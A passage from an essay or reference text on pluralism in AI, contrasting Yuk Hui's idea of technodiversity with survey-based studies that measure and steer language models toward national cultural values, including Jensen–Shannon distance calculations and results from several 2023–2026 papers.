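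Their design has four principles. AI systems should have rich information about their situation (contextual grounding). Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use (community customization). Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval after release (continual adaptation). Authority should be spread over users, developers, platforms and regulators (polycentric governance), which they also expect to make a dangerous concentration of power less likely. They illustrate the need for this design with a technical support assistant and a comedy writing assistant. A mildly offensive joke might be acceptable from the comedy assistant but never from the support assistant. They argue that a single system that had to suit both settings would be bland, even if it were just as capable as the specialized ones.

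This argument strongly supports having many sets of norms but gives little support for having many kinds of technical system. Leibo and colleagues say that developers could branch all the specialized systems off one generic base model, whose provider would maintain the fundamental safety limits. They also describe positive and negative feedback as a universal interface for learning norms. The Korean chatbot and a Brazilian one could then follow quite different norms while sharing a base model, a way of learning and safety limits set by one company. That is consistent with their aim of peaceful coexistence rather than technical variety.

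Bashir, in *some notes on value alignment*, explains why someone who takes Hui seriously would remain dissatisfied. The philosopher Iason Gabriel looks for principles of alignment that people with different values could all accept as fair. Bashir finds this reasonable but asks who controls the procedure. He argues that alignment takes place "downstream" of basic choices about how people conceive of and build a technology, so a system already embeds some values by the time anyone asks whose values it should reflect.

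### How plural answers can share one set of categories

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) gives the most exact version of that worry. It defines an AI system's ontology as the system's practical commitments about what exists, what can be measured, how things relate to one another and what counts as evidence. A model might answer a planning question from several perspectives but rely on a single ontology, assuming in every answer that accessibility is a stable property visible in a photograph.

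Mushkani calls the resulting failure ontological flattening and diagnoses it only when four conditions hold. First, the original concept is contested or depends on its context or history. Second, the system fixes that concept as a restricted category, measure or target. Third, the system erases disagreement and uncertainty, converts them into noise or makes them unavailable to later users. Fourth, the people affected have no meaningful way to contest or revise the result.

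The conditions distinguish flattening from the ordinary simplification that every computer system needs. Mushkani accepts a simplified category if its scope is limited, its makers document their reasons and any dissent, and people can appeal against it. Flattening also differs from bias as engineers usually diagnose it. They look for errors relative to a set of labels, while Mushkani asks whether anyone had good authority to impose those labels.

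One of his cases concerns an image generator for designing inclusive public spaces. Over two years, participants in a process involving 30 community organizations proposed 634 concepts, which workshops consolidated into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. The researchers then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images from a set of 13,462. They used majority voting to turn these judgments into pairs with a preferred and a rejected image, and fine-tuned the generator on those pairs with direct preference optimization, which does not use a reward model.

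In tests, people preferred the fine-tuned generator's images more often than the original's, but neutral judgments were still common. A neutral judgment could mean that two spaces had different advantages, that the pictures didn't show enough, or that the question had no single answer. A pair labelled only with a winner and a loser leaves out both the neutral judgment and the reason for it.

The case only partly meets Mushkani's own four conditions. The concepts were contested and the project did narrow them, but the dataset kept the neutral judgments, even though the training target didn't, and the participants had defined the criteria themselves. It is unclear how far they could revise the criteria or control the model's use afterwards, so Mushkani describes a remaining risk. He notes that the three cases in his paper come from companion projects, and he offers them as illustrations of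 a mechanism rather than as proof.

Another of these projects asked 12 people to describe 100 urban scenes on 30 dimensions. On some dimensions they agreed less than chance would predict, which supports Lee's warning against treating communities as uniform. If 12 people don't share a category when describing the same pictures, a label such as "Korean values" may not refer to a shared category either.

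Mushkani concludes that outcome pluralism, meaning variety in a system's answers, differs from procedural pluralism, where affected people have authority over categories, evidence and revision. In *LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility*, Engelmann and Movva (2025) similarly distinguish pluralism in how developers make a model from pluralism in the values it expresses. Based on his distinction, Mushkani suggests that developers could keep a separate score for each criterion, report neutral judgments as results and give communities the power to pause a release or appeal against a category. These changes would affect governance much more than the training objective.

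A community could rewrite every label in a model's fine-tuning data without changing most of the technical system. Lee points out that before training begins, a model already has an architecture, a system for dividing text into tokens and an objective, and that these determine what counts as data and how to measure error. In pretraining, a prayer and an advertisement are both treated as tokens to predict.

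### Variety in how people build models

In *Model Plurality*, Christina Lu and Max Van Kleek call for multiplicity at every level of making and deploying a model. They divide the process into four areas where people could intervene: data, architecture, fine-tuning and the surrounding ecosystem. For each area, they examine the incentives that keep models alike, the potential benefits of variety and ways to achieve it. They also want new values to be able to emerge, and a system that faithfully reproduced today's survey answers would do little to encourage that.

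Of the AI research proposals considered here, this is the closest to technodiversity because it includes the design of the machine. But it doesn't require a different understanding of the world. Two companies could adopt different network designs because one suits long documents and the other runs efficiently on phones, yet sell the same service to the same customers. Lu and Van Kleek might welcome this, since they hope for more robust models as well as less biased ones, but for Hui both designs would belong to the same cosmotechnics.

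Urbanomic's *Apology for Western Theory of AI*, the afterword to a book on AI and China called *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, takes a different view of technology. It describes technology as "a kind of life" on its own evolutionary path, which human purposes don't fully explain. Its main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that surprised many Western observers in early 2025 by joining the leading makers of open-weights models, which anyone can download and adapt. The afterword presents this as a sign of "open multilingual futures", in which models, training techniques, ways of prompting and applications become so entangled that they delay or reverse the separation of China and the West.

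If that is right, Hui, Mushkani and the others are trying to preserve or design a variety that will mostly arise through exchange. The argument has some force, because techniques move quickly between laboratories in different countries and do not necessarily bring along a cosmology that once belonged to them. But evolution is a single process that has produced an enormous number of species, so the claim that technology evolves leaves open whether it is now producing many kinds or one kind that works in many languages. Species also often diverge when populations become isolated, whereas the afterword's hopes rest on closer connection. Its list of entangled things includes "prompt cosmologies", and a prompt is the easiest part of a system to replace.

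Hui wouldn't count DeepSeek's success as technodiversity just because the company is Chinese. According to La Nación's *En busca de un pensamiento planetario para el siglo XXI*, he argues in *Machine and Sovereignty* that a bipolar or multipolar balance between states would only redistribute power, resources and markets without changing the nature of politics. The reviewer agrees but asks how the change Hui wants could come about, since he doesn't expect a war, a climate collapse or any other outside force to cause it.

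### Could a finding show that a system belongs to another cosmotechnics?

Hui's remark that AI currently has no diversity is hard to check because his definition of cosmotechnics doesn't say how large a group has to share a cosmology and a morality. The Confucian ritual vessel and the Daoist butcher's knife might belong to one Chinese cosmotechnics or to two. If every group with its own outlook has its own cosmotechnics, there are thousands, and some AI developer probably belongs to an unusual one. If only whole civilizations qualify, divided communities count as uniform, although Hui stresses that norms differ within a country.

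*Cultivated Wildness* (Zhang and Cantrell, 2021) extends the word "technodiversity" to landscape design, making it central to a theory in which intelligent machines help to create wild places. One example is a program that controls the valves of two ponds in a simulated stormwater system, based on one in Norfolk, Virginia. The program learned by deep reinforcement learning, a standard method in which a neural network tries actions and receives rewards, in this case for preventing floods and keeping the ponds at the right depth. It found a strategy that its designers hadn't expected, opening and closing the valves repeatedly so that small floods occurred downstream while the total volume stayed under a limit. Zhang and Cantrell value such strategies because they go beyond human habits, and they contrast technodiversity with a single vision of technology driven by optimization and efficiency.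 Yet the program is itself an optimizer that American researchers built with widely used tools, so if it counts as an example of technodiversity, it is hard to see what technology wouldn't.

It is equally unclear who should decide whether a cosmotechnics exists. Hui reconstructed Chinese technical thought from classical concepts, and in the Argia interview he says that others could do the same for Africa or Latin America. The people living there might not recognize themselves in a philosopher's reconstruction, and they would disagree among themselves. A government would have an interest in claiming that its national model represents a distinct civilization. Kasirzadeh's question about who has the authority to choose values therefore applies here too.

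The hardest problem is finding evidence for differences in cosmotechnics. The story of Pao Ding suggests that identical equipment can belong to two cosmotechnics, and the passage on multipolar politics implies that the different equipment of rival countries can belong to the same one. Because cosmotechnics is compatible with both cases, it can't be tested by looking at machines.

Bashir asks how today's technologies would look if a society with completely different foundations had developed them. His example is *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an order in which government drew its legitimacy from harmony with the cosmos rather than from fair procedure. If people there understood technology as a way of harmonizing cosmic and moral order, he suggests, the question of whose values to align it with might never arise separately. He also says that this order isn't possible in a time without a conception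 of Heaven, so nobody can observe how technology would develop under it.

Two of Hui's remarks in the Argia interview suggest a more practical test. He says that cosmologies regulate what people do. A community may refuse to catch small fish, because otherwise there will be none the following year, and its cosmology may also imply that some technologies shouldn't be developed. He also says that a cosmology with no links to the technology in use becomes a separate layer and ends up in a museum. One can therefore ask what would change if the makers and users of a system gave up their cosmology. If they would still build the same system, use it in the same way and refuse the same requests, the cosmology is a separate layer. If a laboratory describes its model in terms of cosmic harmony but chooses the same objective, performance tests and customers as its competitors, that is fairly good evidence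 that its cosmology is a separate layer.

A positive answer is harder to establish. Protecting the fish is not enough, because a marine biologist with no interest in cosmology would also protect them. An unusual design or a refusal is evidence of another cosmotechnics only if there is also evidence about why people chose it, such as a record of what they gave up and their stated reasons at the time. This test goes beyond anything Hui has proposed and depends on judgment, but it allows a claim about cosmotechnics to be shown to be wrong.

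### Levels of difference, strictly and leniently read

It also helps to state at which of the following five levels two systems differ. The levels are this reference's own checklist. Hui doesn't use them, and they overlap only partly with Lu and Van Kleek's four areas. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the Korean chatbot, assuming a Korean company adapted an existing foreign model and sells the result as a general assistant.

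| Level | What can differ | The Korean chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and values | The answers, and the priorities behind them | Different: polite Korean and local advice on family duties |
| Data and language | The texts, languages and examples used in training | Partly different: Korean text added to a foreign model |
| Learning method | The network design, the division into tokens and the training objective | The same |
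| Hardware and suppliers | The chips, the data centres and the companies that provide them | The same |
| Ownership and purpose | Who controls the system, who may change it and what it is for | A different owner with the same purpose |

How many of these levels have to differ depends on how one reads Hui. The names "strict" and "lenient" for the two readings below are also this reference's own. On the strict reading, technodiversity requires difference at every level. Hui's criticism of the Chinese reformers who imported Western machines and tried to keep Chinese thought as the foundation supports this reading, as does his remark about separate layers. On the lenient reading, people can share a technology as long as they use it for different purposes and with a different understanding of what they are doing. The example of the butcher's knife supports this reading, as does Hui's insistence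 that he isn't refusing modern technology.

The strict reading is clear, but it would exclude Pao Ding, who needed no special knife, and perhaps every technology that spread by trade. The lenient reading fits more of Hui's examples but is much easier to abuse, because any company can claim a different understanding. It therefore has to be paired with the question of what would change if that understanding disappeared.

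The Korean chatbot fails the strict reading at the third and fourth levels, and probably the lenient reading too. Its answers differ, but the company wants what other makers of assistants want, and its users ask for and receive advice as they would anywhere else.

Suppose instead that families in one town form a cooperative and run the same model on a rented server. They believe that caring for the old is a shared duty which a machine can't take over, so they limit the chatbot to arranging visits, meals and transport. When the woman asks whether to take the job abroad, it declines to advise her and offers to arrange a conversation with neighbours who have faced the same choice. The members decide together when to change these rules. This system still fails the strict reading, because it uses the same learning method and chips as everyone else. It has a reasonable claim on the lenient reading,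 provided the members would use the chatbot differently if they stopped believing in the duty. They could have set all this up with written instructions and a few rules, without retraining the model. Its weights would then be the same as the company's, and an engineer would have to ask the families why they limited it.

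## What do surveys of cultural alignment measure?

Much of the evidence about how AI systems differ in outputs and values comes from opinion surveys. Researchers give a model a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered and compare its answers with theirs. The makers of the Korean chatbot could use this method to claim that their product is closer to Korean opinion than the foreign model they adapted. The meaning of that claim would depend on the questions, how they collected the model's answers and how they measured closeness.

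### From a questionnaire to a score

The World Values Survey is the most common source of human answers. It has run in seven waves since 1981, and the latest covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Respondents choose from fixed options to say, for example, how strongly they agree that employers should favour people of their own country over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

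Many studies use a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based on ten of the questions. Eight cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride, and the other two are short indices of political priorities and personal autonomy. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of answers that vary most between people, and the top two combinations become the map's axes. One axis runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions, and a model's position is calculated from its own ten answers. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in the answers.

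The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede designed a different questionnaire. Its 2013 version has 24 questions and gives scores on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence.

Researchers can collect a model's answers by reading off the probability it gives to each option, by asking the same question many times and counting the replies, or by having the model state a percentage for each option. They then need a measure of distance. One common choice is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two sets of proportions. Suppose 60% of a country's respondents agree with a statement and 40% disagree, while a model gives "agree" a probability of 90% and "disagree" 10%. Call these P = (0.6, 0.4) and Q = (0.9, 0.1). Their midpoint is M = (0.75, 0.25), and the distance is:

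√[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

The first sum is 0.6 log₂(0.8) + 0.4 log₂(1.6), or about 0.078. The second is 0.9 log₂(1.2) + 0.1 log₂(0.4), or about 0.105. Half their total is 0.091, and the square root of that is the distance, 0.30. The distance is 0 when the proportions are identical, which is the aim of distributional pluralism, and 1 when the two sides share no answers.

Comparing averages can give a very different result. On a five-point scale, a country where everyone answers 3 has the same mean as a country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 5. The distance between the means is 0, but the Jensen–Shannon distance is 1. It would also be 1 if everyone in the second country had answered 4, because the formula ignores the order of the options. The Wasserstein distance, like Jo's measure, takes the order into account, so it is two steps for the split country and one step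 for the country where everyone answered 4. Hofstede's scores and positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map both rest on means, so they can be the same for a population that agrees and one that is deeply divided.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) compares an Anthropic model's answers to 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's global polls with the answers of people in different countries. It measures similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08%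 of Russians chose it. Counting only those two options, the distance is about 0.45 between the model and the Americans and 0.78 between the model and the Russians.

Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from a named country would respond. Its answers became more like that country's overall, but some exaggerated the country's views. About 31% of Russians consider sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when answering for a Russian. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make the model's answers more like those of people who speak these languages.

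*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023, later extended to models from 2024) placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. All five were nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. When Tao and colleagues instructed it to answer as an average person from a named country, its average distance from the 107 countries and territories fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose to 2.43 and from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94. The instruction reduced the distance for 71% of the countries and territories.

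The average remaining distance, 1.57, is about the gap between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay's. Still, a one-sentence instruction moved the model nearly all the way to Jordan's position without changing its weights. A company could therefore report a large gain in cultural alignment after adding a line to its chatbot's instructions.

### Newer models, languages and personas

The lean towards the United States and similar countries persists in later models. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) tested eight models on 144 questions from the latest wave of the World Values Survey. It scored the percentages the models stated with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, on which 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 had the highest average across countries, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt.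 Although it comes from a Chinese company and handles Chinese well, it scored only 0.817 for China when asked in English, slightly below GPT-5's 0.835. Countries ranked in much the same order for DeepSeek-R1 as for GPT-4.

These scores sound high, so Liu and colleagues compared them with a baseline, the average of all countries' answers. For most countries, this average was closer to what people said than DeepSeek-R1's answers were. A score of 0.8 can therefore overstate how much a model has learned about a country.

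Liu and colleagues compared English with the local language in ten countries, using the survey's official translations, and found that the local language improved scores in over 82% of 240 cases. For China, the average score across the eight models rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. Telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person gave 0.836, and doing both gave 0.859. Adding five examples of real Chinese survey results raised the score to 0.877. This contradicts the 2023 result on translation, but the later study used newer models, official translations and a different way of collecting answers, so it is unclear which of these explains the disagreement.

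Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with the last three waves, using 75 questions common to all three. This test included only countries that each model already matched about as well as the global average did. The models were closest to the most recent wave. One likely reason is that contemporary raters supply the feedback for training. If so, "Korean values" in a model would mean roughly the opinions Koreans have held in recent years.

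Instructions that name a country still have uneven effects. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for better instructions for open-weights models. The optimized instructions improved the average match but failed for some countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied Hofstede's dimensions and found that the models' answers for different countries clustered tightly near the middle of almost every scale.

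In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) found larger differences in JEV, a model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. JEV writes no text and returns only a probability for each answer option. The researchers had it answer Hofstede's 24 questions in English and Arabic as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched by age and gender. Each Hofstede score includes a constant chosen by whoever calculates it, and the constants behind the published scores are unknown. The researchers therefore compared the gap between the Saudi and American personas with the gap between the two countries' published scores, rather than comparing JEV's scores with the published ones directly.

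Measured along the direction of the published difference between the countries, the gap between the personas was 87% as large as that difference in English and 62% as large in Arabic. A gap that is roughly right overall can still be wrong on individual dimensions, and the total error in both languages was about 60% of the size of the published difference. On long-term orientation, Saudi personas scored 33 points lower than American ones, whereas Hofstede's Saudi score is 10 points higher than the American score. JEV's Saudi personas attached more importance to national pride and to doing a service for a friend, both of which the index counts as short-term. Age changed the profiles about as much as nationality did.

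In this case, asking in the local language made the national difference smaller. JEV's training data is mainly English, and Arabic wasn't among the languages Liu and colleagues tested, so the benefit of asking in the local language probably depends on the model and the language. JEV's answers were also almost identical each time Asseri and Asseri repeated a question, which shows that a model can be very consistent and still wrong about the people it is answering for.

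### Unstable answers and forced choices

Most survey studies assume that a model has a cultural position and that the questions reveal it. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this assumption on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each model 180 opinion questions and changed only the format, reversing the order of the options or asking for an answer's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing the format often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers.

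They also found that a model's match with a country on some of Hofstede's cultural dimensions did not predict its match on the others. Even prompts optimized to make a model answer like people from a particular country produced erratic patterns of answers, unlike those of human respondents.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, applied a similar test to the Inglehart–Welzel map with 12 models. For each model and question, they added the spread of answers across random seeds to the spread across 30 wordings of the instructions, then divided the total by the spread between models' average answers. In 49 of 117 cases the ratio was above 1, meaning that the noise was larger than the differences between models. Tone had its largest effect on Mistral-7B, moving it 2.41 map units, which is about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the earlier study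 by Tao and colleagues.

Yet all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in its self-expression half, including the Chinese models Qwen and Yi. Their ratio measures whether one can tell models apart, which is hard when they all lean the same way, so a high ratio is compatible with a real shared lean. Liu and colleagues also found that shuffling the options barely changed which countries a model matched best, with a correlation of at least 0.966 between the original and new country scores for every model. Averaging over many questions seems to cancel out much of the noise. Surveys can therefore show that a model is closer to Americans than to Egyptians more reliably than they can show its exact position on a map or its opinion on one question.

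Forced choice also makes a model appear to have a preference even if it has no stable one. Khan and colleagues re-examined a study in which models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. When they let the model say it was indifferent, the study's main findings no longer held.

Refusals also affect the results. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every instruction, and the Arabic-language model AceGPT-7B refused the question on national pride, so neither model could be placed on the map. This is a problem for studies of localized models, because a refusal may be one of the clearest signs of what a model's makers consider proper.

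Translation matters for the human data too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which Alemán and Woods argued that World Values Survey scores are not really comparable across countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. If so, the benchmark is least reliable for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and Myanmar, where models look furthest from the population. Wightman and colleagues add that models have probably seen the survey's questions and published results during training.

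### Nation and culture

Comparing models with national averages treats each country as one culture. Some social scientists find that values vary much more within countries than between them, while others defend the nation as a strong cultural unit. Wightman and colleagues instead compared models with individual people. They put questions from the European Social Survey of 2023–24 to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, then scored each model's agreement with each of 50,116 respondents from 29 European countries and Israel.

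The models agreed most with Swedes and least with Bulgarians, an average difference of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The widest gap within any one social characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants and the religious groups that matched the models least, Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People with more education and fewer money worries were also closer to the models. Wightman and colleagues then reweighted the data so that every country had a similar mix of social groups. The differences between countries hardly changed, so they don't simply reflect some countries having more graduates or more religious people.

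For most models, country alone explained between 15% and 22% of the variation in individual scores, at least as much as 15 social characteristics combined. Together they explained at most 43%. So even if the chatbot matched the Korean average well, its makers would not know which Koreans it matched. Country explained much less for most of the models on 21 questions about general values. Questions about trust in institutions or European integration may reflect national politics as much as culture.

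The scoring method may also favour models that choose middling answers. For each question, it divides the gap between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options, then subtracts the result from 1. On a five-point scale, a model that answers 3 never scores below 0.6, whereas a model that answers 1 scores 0.2 against someone who chose 5. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.745, and tended to choose the middle of the scale. Wightman and colleagues checked whether a tendency to choose extreme or middling answers explained their main results and concluded that it didn't, though it may have affected some models.

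In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) reject survey statistics as a test of culture. They define a group's culture as what its members recognize as their own, which often has little to do with class or education. Their example is fado, a Portuguese style of song that people of every level of education enjoy. Instead of using surveys, they built a test of 327 short factual questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer. The questions resemble casual conversation and don't name the country, as in "In what year did the republican revolution take place?"

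Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama with extra training on Portuguese, answered 39.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 25.7% for the original Llama. The two scored almost the same on a more conventional test. But when Branco and colleagues told the models to assume a Portuguese context, the original Llama scored 63.3% and Gervásio 60.9%. At this size, the extra training seems to have changed which country the model assumed more than what it knew about Portugal.

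This result is useful for judging localized models, because users rarely state their nationality before asking a question. However, the test still treats Portugal as one culture, because each question has a single correct answer and can't record disagreement among Portuguese people. Knowing the date of a revolution is also weak evidence of what someone values.

### What representative answers leave out

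Supporters of surveys can reply that the World Values Survey draws on large, nationally representative samples. Tao and colleagues point out that it covers countries with over 90% of the world's population, and that people's answers have been shown to correlate with their behaviour. By contrast, nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote the Portuguese questions, which a separate team then checked. If the company claims that its chatbot reflects Korean values, a representative survey is better evidence than a philosopher's reading of classical texts or the impressions of the company's staff. Surveys also keep each person's answers, so researchers can preserve disagreement by not averaging them.

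But representative sampling determines only who answers the questions. Researchers have already chosen the categories, which are part of what Mushkani calls an ontology. In one of the map's ten questions, people rate the importance of God on a numerical scale. A Korean family that performs rites for its ancestors could give a low number, and its ten answers would not describe the vessels, the food or the duties of each relative. A survey can record a belief about duty, but a cosmotechnics also includes what people do with their tools, which these questions don't cover.

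Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers, too, may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversation. The answers also don't measure who can change the system or what people use it for. The cooperative's chatbot would have the same position on the map as the company's without the families' instructions, but with them it would decline the questions and, like Llama 3.1-8B, have no position.

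## Does steering a model toward a culture preserve the difference?

If a chatbot's survey answers differ too much from those of Koreans, its makers can steer it, moving it toward a chosen viewpoint by prompting, fine-tuning or editing its internal activations. This usually improves the survey score, but the model can move closer to the typical Korean answer while losing much of what distinguishes Koreans from other people or from one another. Hui's account of feedback suggests why the makers of a general model might benefit from such differences without preserving them.

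### Recursivity and the unexpected

Recursivity is Hui's term for a process that keeps returning to itself and changes each time. In conversation with Lovink (2019), in *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*, he compares it to a spiral, in which every loop differs from the last. He pairs it with contingency, meaning whatever happens to a system that doesn't follow from its design. A mechanical watch stops when one gear fails, because each gear drives the next. A recursive system can absorb such an accident and improve because of it. Hui says that living organisms and machine learning both do this.

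In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) describes the loop as one in which a learning machine can separate noise and failure from the inputs it needs, interpret unexpected events and use them to improve its decisions. The machine still needs people to mark its decisions right or wrong, and Hui notes that poorly paid workers in developing countries do much of this work. Pretraining fits this description well, because the texts a model predicts poorly tend to change it most. *Yuk Hui's Axio-Cosmology of the Unknown* (2020), a review of *Recursivity and Contingency*, contrasts static databases, which store and retrieve, with newer technologies that learn by induction.

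Hui traces recursivity to Kant's reflective judgment, which seems to conflict with his later argument that AI falls short of such judgment. The 2023 essay partly answers this by calling the machine's reflection "purely formal" and therefore unable to deal with content. On this view, a chatbot could adjust to Korean complaints about its advice without understanding what is at stake for the families.

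He also has a political worry. He told Lovink that machines are growing into gigantic systems that organize human lives and social orders, and that philosophy must resist their "totalizing tendency". In the same interview he asked whether Huawei, the Chinese company then caught in the struggle between the United States and China, would develop its own operating system or only "another version of Android coded in Chinese".

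Hui doesn't apply this to models tuned for a user or a culture, so what follows is an inference. If a learning system improves by taking in what it didn't expect, it can take in cultural difference too. Suppose Korean users complain that a foreign chatbot's advice about parents is cold. The company fine-tunes the model on their complaints, which makes it suit Korea better and makes it harder for a Korean rival with another approach to compete. The Koreans' difference has become training data for a system that otherwise stays the same, which can be called absorption. Personalization could have the same effect on differences between individuals.

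This inference can be tested, at least for the model's answers. Under absorption, the answers would match the target group more closely while the answers for different groups became more alike, or while those for other groups became less accurate. Under preservation, the answers for two groups would differ about as much as the groups themselves do, and in the same direction, including on questions outside the training data. They would also still reflect the minorities within each group.

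### Country prompts and personas

A country prompt is a line of text that a user or company adds to the question, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The model learned from a great deal of text about Jordan, for example, so mentioning Jordan makes answers consistent with that text more likely. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, and may specify age, sex and education as well as country.

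Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared three wordings: "I am from [country]", "Answer as if you are from [country]" and "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four leading models, for 13 countries and in seven languages. They measured how far each answer was from the country's real answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this with the distance for the model's answer to the plain question in English. The table shows how much closer the models' answers moved to the country's on average, with negative numbers meaning they moved further away.

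| Model | Local language only | "I am from" | "Answer as if" | "How do you think" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The starting distances averaged between 0.31 and 0.37, so even the best prompts reduced them by only about a fifth. Some distance is unavoidable because each model gave a single answer to each question. If 60% of a country choose one of two options and 40% choose the other, the best single answer is 0.4 away. Gemini's results also leave out the fifth of questions on which it refused or hedged when asked to forecast.

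"I am from" is the closest of the three to ordinary personalization. It moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.166 on average but brought them only 0.007 closer to those of the user's country. Wedgwood and colleagues leave open whether a model should change its opinions at all when it learns where a user comes from.

The models did best on large, well-known contrasts. On religiosity, GPT-5.4 broadly reproduced the real order of countries, with the Arabic-speaking ones well above the world average and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it. This is the best evidence for preservation in any of the four studies. But the same model greatly overestimated trust in institutions in India and missed its unusually high level in China. Prompts helped little where only a small adjustment was needed. GPT-5.4's forecasts came only 0.010 closer to the real results for Great Britain, and Qwen's moved further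 away for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. Because there was one answer per question, the test can't show whether a model represents disagreement within a country.

Three models built for particular languages forecast no better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Jais, an Arabic model, moved further from the answers given in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, by 0.022 on average, while all four general models moved closer. Jais is small, at about eight billion weights, and its size may explain this more than its Arabic training does.

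### Fine-tuning on a group's answers

Cultural fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Engineers turn survey records into training examples, each containing a description of a respondent, a survey question and that person's answer as the target. They hope the model will learn how people with similar backgrounds tend to respond.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, steered six open models with four to nine billion weights, using 20 World Values Survey respondents from each of 14 countries. They then tested the models on other respondents with 31 questions. Their alignment score, out of 100, is the average similarity between a model's answer and the real person's, with partial credit for nearby options. Their diversity score is 100 minus the similarity, measured the same way, between the model's answers for two people from different countries. A score of 0 means the model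 always gives both people the same answer. Real respondents scored 37.9.

Fine-tuning improved alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but also reduced diversity in every model. Diversity scores ranged from 17.5 to 31.2 before fine-tuning and were all below 11 afterwards. In the most extreme case, a version of Gemma 2 trained without American and Australian data gained 2.2 points of alignment while its diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5. This is close to what we would expect from absorption, since the models matched people better on average but hardly distinguished between countries.

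The answers to one question show how this happened. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the models falling back on a cautious middle option. Under their scoring, "trust somewhat" would have been a better single guess, because an option that more than half of people choose always has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers.

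Some of the lost diversity may not be cultural. The human score of 37.9 includes ordinary disagreement between individuals, which would exist even if all 14 countries had identical opinions, and a model's score before training may include random variation. Zhang and colleagues also made the models always give their most probable answer, so a model that had learned a 70/30 split for one country and a 55/45 split for another would give the same answer for both. The finding is therefore strong evidence about what users would see, but weaker evidence about what the model had learned.

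The effect on minorities was mixed. In the Nigerian group that the models matched worst, Qwen2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6. Zhang and colleagues describe damage to this group across model families, but three of the six models matched it better after training on the full data. All six matched it worse when the American and Australian data were left out of training, and the reason isn't obvious.

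They suspect that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network, but they don't claim to have shown the cause. In most tests, fewer than 10% of the units most active before fine-tuning were still among the most active afterwards. They tested only ordinary fine-tuning, so training on preferences might have different effects.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked how correcting a model for one group affects everyone else. They built 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States, varying sex, age and education, and asked each one 100 times to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. None of their three models matched its home country best. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B matched Chinese personas worst, because it tended to answer 7 or 8, while 52% of Chinese respondents answer 1.

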